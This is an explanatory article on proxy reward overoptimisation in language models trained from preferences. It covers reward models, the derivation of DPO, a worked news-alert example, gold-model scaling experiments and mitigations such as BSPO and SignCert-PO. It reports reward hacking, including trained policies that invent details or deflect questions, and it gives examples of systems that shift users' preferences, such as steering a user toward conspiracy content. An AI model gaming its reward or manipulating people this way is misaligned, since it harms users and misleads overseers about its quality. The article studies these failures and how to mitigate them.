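# Proxy reward overoptimisation in language-model decision policies trained from preferences

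## How logged records become a trained policy

Proxy reward overoptimisation is a failure that can occur when developers train a machine-learning system to score well on a measurable stand-in for the result they want. At first the result improves as the score rises, but past some point the score keeps rising while the result gets worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) define overoptimisation as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. They treat it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) count overoptimisation among several near-synonyms for reward hacking.

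Some organisations let language models choose actions, such as the next remark to a student, the next video to show, the wording of an advertisement or a drug dose. A model used this way is a decision policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The operator wants a long-run result, such as learning, retention or survival, but that result arrives late and has many other causes. So the operator trains the model on a proxy reward, a score that is available sooner.

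A hypothetical news app sends each reader one alert a day. Its owner wants readers to still be subscribed in six months, but has only a log of who each reader was, which alert was sent and whether the reader opened it.

### From records to a reward model

In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) describe logged data of this kind as triples: a situation $x$, the action $y$ taken in it, and a number for the outcome, such as 1 for a thumbs up. The behaviour policy is whatever chose the actions. At the news app it was a desk of human editors. Elsewhere it may be an earlier recommender system or the doctors on a ward, and often nobody can specify the probabilities with which it chose.

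*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard recipe for training language models from preferences, in which a model writes two answers to the same prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. Logs rarely contain such pairs. They record what a reader did with the one alert she got, but not what she would have done with a different one. Richemond and colleagues make the same point about user logs in general, noting that paired preferences are expensive to collect and do not occur naturally.

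A reward model fills the gap. It is a model, fitted to data, that predicts how good an action is in a given situation. Where the log holds single outcomes, the developer can fit it as an ordinary predictor: given this reader and this alert, how likely is an opening? Where comparisons exist, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two rewards into the probability that one action beats the other:

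$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two actions with equal rewards each win half the time. An action whose reward is one point higher wins about 73 per cent of comparisons, and one whose reward is three points higher wins about 95 per cent. These rates depend only on the difference in reward, so adding the same constant to every action's reward in a situation doesn't change them.

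To fit the reward model, the developer writes $y_w$ for the winner of each recorded comparison and $y_l$ for the loser, and minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

This is the loss of a yes-or-no classifier, and it is small when the model scores the winner well above the loser. Rafailov and colleagues note that people commonly build the model by adding one linear layer, which outputs a single number, to the top of a fine-tuned language model.

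### From scores to preference pairs

The developer also needs a language model that can already produce plausible actions, usually after some fine-tuning on good examples. This is the reference policy. For each situation in the log, the developer samples several candidate actions from it and runs the reward model on every one. The candidate with the highest score becomes "chosen" and the one with the lowest becomes "rejected", and together they make a preference pair. (Keeping the top candidate and skipping any further training is a method in its own right, best-of-n.)

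Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, built their pairs in this way for general instruction following. They sampled responses from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ranked them with a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model. They compared three training schedules. Offline training generates all responses before training begins, online training generates new ones from the current policy at each step, and semi-online training refreshes the generator every few steps. On a benchmark judged by GPT-4, the starting model had a win rate of 27.3 per cent, the offline version 53.2 and the online version 83.1.

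That is a large gain from refreshing the candidates, as judged by another model. But in the case of a decision policy, nobody sent the sampled alerts to readers, so all the information in the pairs about how readers would react comes from the reward model. With each refresh, the reward model scores actions further from those in the log.

### The objective and its solution

Training on such scores has to balance two things. The operator wants actions with high reward, and wants the policy to stay near the reference. The standard measure of distance is the KL divergence,

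$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which is zero when the trained policy $\pi$ and the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ agree and grows as $\pi$ puts weight on actions that the reference rarely takes. The objective subtracts it from the expected reward, at a price $\beta$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

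The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the policy can move from its starting point to raise its score. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The method therefore has a built-in guard against overoptimisation, but how well the guard works depends on the chosen value of $\beta$.

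The best policy under this objective has an exact formula. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and the terms then fit into one logarithm:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over the actions. Call its sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it:

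$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The first is non-negative and equals zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the minimiser.

The formula multiplies each action's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior belief and the exponential factor as evidence that updates it. An action with zero reference probability stays at zero whatever its reward, but a tiny probability can become much larger because the exponential factor can grow without limit as $\beta$ shrinks.

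### The DPO loss

For a language model the formula is hard to use directly, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write. Developers long got round this with reinforcement learning: sample from the policy, score the samples, adjust, repeat. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the loop by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

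The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every action in a situation. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. Put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, take the negative logarithm and average over the preference pairs, and the result is the DPO loss:

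$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen action relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger for pairs that the implicit reward currently puts in the wrong order. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert warns that readers often mistake DPO for a method that trains the policy without any reward model, when it does learn one. A developer who drops the separate reward model and trains on human pairs still has a proxy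 reward, which is now implicit in the policy.

DPO's match to the closed-form solution assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which an action with a slightly higher reward wins only slightly more often than it loses. The pipeline here breaks that assumption because a reward model ranks the candidates and the higher score always wins, whether the lead is a hundredth of a point or three points. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between chosen and rejected widens, without reaching a minimum at any finite gap, so how far the policy moves depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps as well as $\beta$. Lambert lists a related weakness, that DPO weights every pair equally although preference data often contain more information than a binary choice. The closed form is therefore an idealisation of these systems, but it shows clearly how optimisation pressure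 affects an error in the reward.

### Three alerts

Suppose the alerts at the news app come in three kinds. A is a bare headline. B is a headline with a useful line of context. C is an alarmist teaser that the editors almost never send. The reference policy imitates the editors and picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The true long-run values of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 0. The reward model scores A and B correctly but scores C at 2.5.

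At $\beta=1$ the three weights are $0.60\,e^{1}\approx1.63$, $0.39\,e^{2}\approx2.88$ and $0.01\,e^{2.5}\approx0.12$. Dividing each by their sum, about 4.63, gives the probabilities in the second row below. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 1.41 | 1.38 | 0 |
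| β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 1.66 | 1.60 | 0.13 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 2.05 | 1.67 | 0.96 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 2.40 | 0.42 | 3.33 |

Down to $\beta=0.25$, training appears to improve both the proxy reward and the true value. By then the policy has nearly stopped sending bare headlines and mostly sends B. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.1 leads to overoptimisation. The expected proxy reward rises from 2.05 to 2.40, while the true value drops from 1.67 to 0.42, far below the app's 1.38 before training. Judging from these four rows alone, 0.25 would seem the best setting, but a finer sweep puts the peak of the true value at about 1.75, near $\beta=0.38$, so the decline has already begun by the third row.

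C causes the collapse, and the formula shows how. The odds of C against B are

$$\frac{\pi^*(C)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{0.01}{0.39}\,e^{0.5/\beta}.$$

C starts with odds of 39 to 1 against it relative to B. Its reward of 2.5 points is entirely error, but it is half a point higher than B's. At $\beta=1$, that half point multiplies C's odds by only 1.6, so C remains much less likely than B. The factor rises to 7.4 at $\beta=0.25$ and 148 at $\beta=0.1$, where C overtakes B. The KL penalty for a given shift in probabilities shrinks in proportion to $\beta$, and below about 0.14 it is too small to stop the erroneous half-point lead from making C more likely than B.

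Ordinary testing would barely reveal the fault. The reward model's average error on alerts that the reference policy sends is 0.025 points. Given two alerts of different kinds drawn from that policy, it picks the better one about 96 per cent of the time, and every mistake involves C.

The pair-building step does not filter out C either. If the developer samples eight candidates per reader, C appears at least once for about 8 per cent of readers. Because C has the top score, the step labels it "chosen" nearly every time it appears.

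### Why the score for C might be wrong

Nothing so far explains where the 2.5 came from. It could have arisen in three quite different ways, which need different fixes.

A reward model can misjudge a kind of alert because the log contains few examples of it. In a log of a thousand alerts, about ten are of kind C. Perhaps eight of those went out on a day of real emergencies, when readers opened everything. The log has little else to correct the impression that readers want alerts of kind C, so the reward model extrapolates from those few. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training data and on the optimised policy's outputs. In one of its examples, a reward model may learn that longer answers tend to win, which holds well enough until a policy starts writing very long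 ones.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimisation as this kind of shift. The reward model learns from one policy's outputs, then has to score outputs that drift further from them with every policy update. The paper proposes refitting the reward model during training, giving more weight to examples that the current policy would be likely to produce. This method improved on baselines in summarisation and chatbot tasks, but it requires the probability with which the original policy produced each example, which is unknown for alerts that human editors chose.

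Aouad and colleagues give a minimal mathematical model of the problem, in which each response has its own independent reward and the training data consist of $M$ pairwise comparisons. Those comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses. For every other response, the best available estimate is the overall average, whatever method is used to fit the proxy. Independence is a strong assumption, since real reward models generalise between similar actions, but it is a fair approximation for rare actions in a log.

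With only ten records of C, the reward model could as easily have scored it too low as too high, but the two errors have different effects. Training makes an action rarer if its score is too low, which does little harm beyond a missed chance, and more common if its score is too high. When many rare actions have random errors in their scores, a strongly optimised policy therefore ends up choosing the overestimated ones.

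The score may instead correctly predict the wrong thing. Suppose the editors had sent C fifty thousand times and readers do open it more than anything else. The reward model would then predict openings correctly but be useless for predicting subscriptions, and more records of the same kind would only make its predictions of openings more certain. This wrong-target problem is common in recommendation. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes it as ordinary industry practice to predict the chance of a brief engagement with each item and show the item with the highest chance, even when the service deals with the same person for years.

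Companies do this because the better target is hard to train on. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, a study from the image-sharing service Pinterest, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain that records of people returning are sparse and delayed, and that nobody can say with confidence which earlier recommendation led them to return. To find behaviours within a session that might serve instead, the team took users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks and identified the roughly 4 per cent who were then active on at least three days in each of the next two.

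Clicks were a poor guide to whether users would return. They correlated positively with a later return when the normalisation did not account for how much each user browsed, but negatively when the analysts measured clicks per item shown, relative to each user's own recent habit. Saving items and following a trail from one item to related ones correlated positively with returning under both methods. These are correlations, and the model used for the screening predicted returns only moderately well (an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). However, they show that a reward model could predict clicks very well and still push a service in the wrong direction.

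Finally, the policy can change the people it acts on. Readers who get an alarmist alert every morning may start to ignore everything else. The policy will then have made C's high score accurate, in a sense. The old log could not have contained this effect, and a new log would seem to support the policy.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a small example of the same structure in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A system can show conspiracy content to a user called Bob or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates the content at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates it at +100 each time. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will always expose him if it has more than two steps, because two later ratings of +100 outweigh the first −100. Bob would object to this policy before exposure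 but not afterwards, and no policy is best by both his original and his later standards.

A reward model fitted once to old records and then frozen avoids the incentive to influence people, but Carroll and colleagues argue that it ties the policy to what people wanted when their preferences were measured. Their example is a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a user's unhealthy thoughts because he endorsed them when the developers learned his preferences. Most of the systems in question optimise one step at a time, which Carroll and colleagues find removes some incentives to influence people but can create others. They also compare eight ways of defining the objective when preferences change. Each one either rewards influence that people might not want or is so cautious that in many settings it permits no action.

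If the log has too few records of C, collecting more would fix the problem. If the policy is trained on the wrong target, the log has to record a different outcome. If the policy changes people, no log from before its launch is enough, and the operator has to observe what happens to them after launch and decide which of their preferences should count.

### Judging a policy from the same log

Before launch, the owner of the news app will want to know how well the new policy would perform. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from data logged under another policy. All its estimators depend in some way on overlap, the condition that the behaviour policy sometimes took the actions the new policy would take. Training has a similar requirement. Richemond and colleagues propose a method that learns from single outcomes without building pairs. Their proof that it has a unique best solution assumes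 that the logged actions cover exactly the actions the reference policy could take.

Overlap is a matter of degree. The policy at $\beta=0.1$ sends C to 79 per cent of readers, but only ten logged records out of a thousand involve C, so an estimate of the policy's performance from the log would have a very wide margin of error. If the editors had never sent C, the log could not be used to estimate that performance at all. If the log records openings, even the best estimate measures only openings and does not correct a wrong target. A team in a hurry might skip the log and score the new policy with the reward model that trained it, which would give 2.40, the highest score in the table.

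## Measuring overoptimisation with a stand-in for the true reward

The table for the news app listed the true value of each alert, which no real operator knows. To measure true value for a real language model, researchers would need to collect new human judgements of its answers at every stage of training, and enough of them to detect small changes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a model in place of the human judges.

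Their "gold" model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which had trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. The team treated its score as the true reward. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest as a test set. Each smaller model was a proxy whose errors the team could measure. They optimised a policy against one proxy at a time and scored the policy's answers with the gold model as they went.

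In most runs the policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, which the team had already fine-tuned on human demonstrations. They optimised it either with best-of-n, where the optimisation gets stronger as n grows, or with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps. In all but one set of PPO runs, they switched off the penalty in the KL-regularised objective, so little except stopping the training kept the policy near its starting point.

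### Two curves and their peaks

Under both optimisers the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and set the initial policy's score to zero. Two simple formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

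The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the measured gold scores separately for each optimiser and proxy. This $\beta$ is not the KL weight from the training objective. A large $\beta$ means the gains diminish quickly.

Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n,

$$\frac{d}{dd}\big(\alpha d - \beta d^2\big) = \alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta},$$

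where the gold score is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For reinforcement learning,

$$\frac{d}{dd}\big(\alpha d - \beta d\log d\big) = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right),$$

where the gold score is $\beta d$. Past its peak, the best-of-n curve loses all its gains at twice the peak distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve takes $e$ times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence, to do the same.

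With made-up coefficients $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the best-of-n peak is at $d=2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 candidates. Drawing many more would raise the proxy score but make the chosen answers worse.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to $n=1{,}000$, and the new scores followed the curve when they extended the experiment to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it probably fails for very small $d$. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is the only score an operator can see, and locating the peak requires gold scores.

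Why should the gold score fall at all, instead of just rising more slowly than the proxy? Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average,

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

points of gold reward. If the noise varies as much as the reward itself, half of each gain is real. However, the fraction is always positive, so noise of this kind makes the proxy disappointing without ever making further optimisation harmful. The measured declines need another cause. The team's main suspect is that the policy moves to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

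### How far best-of-n moves a policy

Gao and colleagues did not have to estimate the KL divergence for best-of-n, because a formula gives it:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

To derive it, rank every possible answer by its reward and let $u$ be the fraction of the reference policy's answers that score lower. A single draw from the reference policy has a $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, which is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor under the new policy:

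$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

since the last integral equals $-1/n$. For $n=16$, this is $2.77 - 0.94$, or about 1.84. Going from 16 candidates to 1,000 raises it only to 5.9, so best-of-n covers distance slowly and at growing expense.

The derivation assumes that no two draws tie, but real policies sometimes produce the same answer twice, and a duplicate adds no new option. The news app is an extreme case because it has only three kinds of alert. Best-of-16 picks C whenever C is among the sixteen draws, which happens about 15 per cent of the time, and otherwise almost always picks B. Calculating the divergence directly from those probabilities gives 1.06, well below the 1.84 that the derivation gives.

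Later papers therefore treat the formula as an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it with similar bounds for other measures of divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes an estimator that accounts for the chosen answer's probability under the reference policy. The correction is usually negligible for a paragraph of text, because any exact wording is very unlikely, but it matters for policies that choose from a short list, such as a few alert types or dose levels.

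Even an exact KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisers. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced a far larger divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement or damage. Some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two optimisers looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

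### What changes the peak

With the policy and the amount of data held constant, the fitted $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, roughly with the logarithm of its size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fit every proxy. A larger proxy therefore allowed more optimisation of the policy before the gold score began to fall.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes brought it to 0.684, with no change in the gold score after optimisation. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought the loss to 0.655 and gave much better gold scores. This suggests that training longer on ten records of a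 rare action would do little to improve a model's estimate of that action's value.

Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. The experiments covered only these two sizes, so they are weak evidence about today's much larger models.

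The KL penalty result raises the most doubt about the standard recipe. Increasing the penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point but didn't change the gold score at any given distance, so it worked like stopping training early. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, because the policy reached higher proxy scores at the same distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty can limit how far a policy moves but can't improve its gold score at a given distance.

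Fresh labels can. Suppose a developer trains a new reward model $k$ times on the way to distance $d$, so that each one has to guide the policy over only $d/k$. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k),$$

which is $\beta d\log k$ more than with one reward model. This is a calculation from the fitted curve, not an experiment, and it must break down for large $k$. It also assumes a labeller on call. The news app can get fresh labels only by sending the new alerts to readers.

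### Keeping the policy where the reward model has data

The gold-model design is still in regular use in 2026, and the gold score also rises and then falls with other kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for marking an answer. In a run on medical questions, the gold score on a harder outside benchmark peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72 per cent. Most recent work, though, uses the design to compare remedies for overoptimisation.

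If reward models fail on unfamiliar answers, one remedy is to restrict the policy to the kind of text on which the reward model trained. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. Their gold model had 8 billion parameters and their proxies had between 774 million and 2.7 billion. Each proxy had a second output, called the behaviour policy, which estimated how likely each next token (a word or piece of a word) was in the reward model's training data. A token is "supported" if its probability under the behaviour policy is above zero or, in practice, above one in ten thousand.

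To check the idea, they collected answers that a policy produced during ordinary PPO training and compared each with the initial model's answer to the same prompt. The proxy agreed with the gold model about which answer was better 75.9 per cent of the time when the policy's answer contained only supported tokens, but only 58.1 per cent of the time when it contained unsupported tokens, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. In two repeat runs, agreement was also lower for answers with unsupported tokens, by 9 and 16 points. The share of answers with unsupported tokens grew as training went on.

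Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), changes the estimate of future reward that reinforcement learning relies on. Write $s$ for the text so far, $a$ for the next token, $s'$ for the text after adding it and $\pi_b$ for the behaviour policy. The method defines the value of a token as

$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } \pi_b(a\mid s) > 0,\\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

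where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $Q_{\min}$ is as low as any value could be. Unsupported tokens always look like the worst option, so the policy learns to avoid them. A policy that avoids them entirely gets the usual values for everything else. A KL penalty, by contrast, charges for every departure from the initial policy, including departures into territory the reward model knows well.

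With all three proxies, the gold score under BSPO kept rising alongside the proxy score. Most of the alternatives, including plain PPO, a KL penalty and two ways of pooling four reward models, overoptimised to some degree. BSPO also kept improving at KL divergences where the penalised policies had begun to decline. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealised version converges to the best of the supported policies, but "best" means best according to the reward model.

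Support is also a rough test of how reliable the reward model is. If each alert at the news app counted as a single action, C would easily pass a threshold of one in ten thousand, because it makes up one alert in a hundred. BSPO rules out actions that are nearly absent from the data, but it still relies on the reward model to score those that are scarce.

### Discounting fragile judgements

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) looks at single training steps instead. It starts from Dr.GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores them and subtracts the group's average from each score to get that answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so an error in the reward does most harm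 when it flips the advantage's sign.

The method, SignCert-PO, measures how easily that could happen. The linear layer at the top of a typical reward model takes a weighted sum of an answer's numerical features $h_j$, with weights $w$. If $\bar h$ is the group's average feature list, the advantage is $A_j = w\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$. Changing the weights by $\delta$ changes the advantage by $\delta\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$, which is at most $\|\delta\|\,\|h_j-\bar h\|$. The smallest change that can flip the sign therefore has size

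$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}.$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$. An answer with $\Delta_j = 2\epsilon$ therefore has half its usual influence. When $\Delta_j$ is below $\epsilon$, the factor is negative, so training pushes the answer in the opposite direction to the reward model's signal. The developer sets $\epsilon$ by choosing what share of each batch to reverse. The method does not need extra reward models or the original preference data, and it adds almost no computing time.

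The team fine-tuned small open models (Pythia and Qwen2.5) and trained proxy reward models of the same size as the policies. The gold model was either Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, or OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR) and following general instructions (AlpacaFarm). The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the gold model preferred the policy's answer to the reference answer. "Ensemble" penalises disagreement among three reward models, and AdvPO subtracts an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty.

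| Task and policy | Before RL | Dr.GRPO | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
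| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO ranks first in five of the six rows. On AlpacaFarm, ordinary reinforcement learning left both policies worse than before training, which is a plain case of overoptimisation. BSPO is clearly best in the second row but does badly in others, and twice ends below the starting policy. Some caution is due with the BSPO results because Ono and colleagues found no public code for it and wrote their own version, and four of its six results come from a single run.

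Much of SignCert-PO's 39-point lead over Dr.GRPO in the first row comes from the choice of stopping point. Dr.GRPO peaked at 55.8 per cent during training before collapsing to 21.0, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1 and finished at 60.0. SignCert-PO's main advantage here is that it doesn't collapse, which is valuable to an operator who can't tell when to stop training.

But the same operator would also have to choose the share of answers to reverse. In the first row the best setting was 40 per cent, and at 10 per cent SignCert-PO scored 20.3, no better than Dr.GRPO. For Qwen 1.5B on the same task, 10 per cent was the best setting and larger shares did worse. Ono and colleagues selected the settings for every method by the gold model's win rate on the evaluation prompts themselves. This treats the methods alike, but it means the results show how well SignCert-PO performs when it is tuned with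 information that nobody has outside the experiment.

More data narrowed the gap, as Gao and colleagues' work would suggest. When the Pythia 1B proxy was trained on about five times as many preference pairs, Dr.GRPO's win rate rose from 21 to 63 per cent, and SignCert-PO's best was 68 per cent. Collecting more labels, where affordable, may help as much as using a cleverer algorithm.

### The gold model's own mistakes

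All of these measurements treat the score from a "gold" model as the true reward. Gao and colleagues give an example in which that score is odd. They used best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter proxy to answer the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the chosen answer was "A sponge", which is correct, and its gold score was 0.48. With a hundred, the chosen answer was about a tornado and scored −0.34. With 30,000, it was about a pothole and scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. One riddle is weak evidence about averages over many prompts, but a person grading these answers would have produced a different curve.

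Rescoring outputs with a different judge partly checks whether a result depends on the original one. Ono and colleagues rescored their Pythia 1B summaries with Gemma-3-27B, a Google model from a different family. SignCert-PO's win rate fell from 60.0 to 43.7 per cent and Dr.GRPO's from 21.0 to 13.3, but the order of the methods stayed the same. With GPT-4.1 Nano as judge, SignCert-PO scored 78.5. The ranking therefore seems fairly robust, but the size of any gain depends heavily on the judge. Dai and colleagues ran a similar check in which GPT-4o imitated human evaluators. Plain PPO beat the initial model in 50.8 per cent of comparisons after 79 training steps and 46.8 per cent after 158, while BSPO rose from 57.5 to 61.5 per cent. This supports their main result, but the evaluator was again a language model, and they note that real people are less consistent than models.

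If the proxy and the gold model make the same mistake, a policy can exploit it and raise both scores. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to human labels. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used direct tests of behaviour alongside two gold models. Between 41 and 66 per cent of the proxy gain was not matched by gold reward. The gold score levelled off without falling, which would have looked harmless without the behavioural tests. In those tests, policies trained on a proxy that favoured confident specifics invented details about nonexistent things 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Policies trained on the other proxy, which favoured displays of diligence, deflected 67 to 98 per cent of factual questions.

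### A wrong target leaves no trace

The design has a more basic limit, which better judges would not remove. Write $P$ for the proxy's score, $G$ for the gold model's and $V$ for the long-run value of an action. The proxy's total error splits into two parts:

$$P - V = (P - G) + (G - V).$$

A gold-model experiment measures the gap between the proxy reward and the gold model's reward. It sets the mismatch between labels and what people really want to zero, because the gold model both supplies the labels and scores the results. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work and describe the mismatch as a separate source of overoptimisation.

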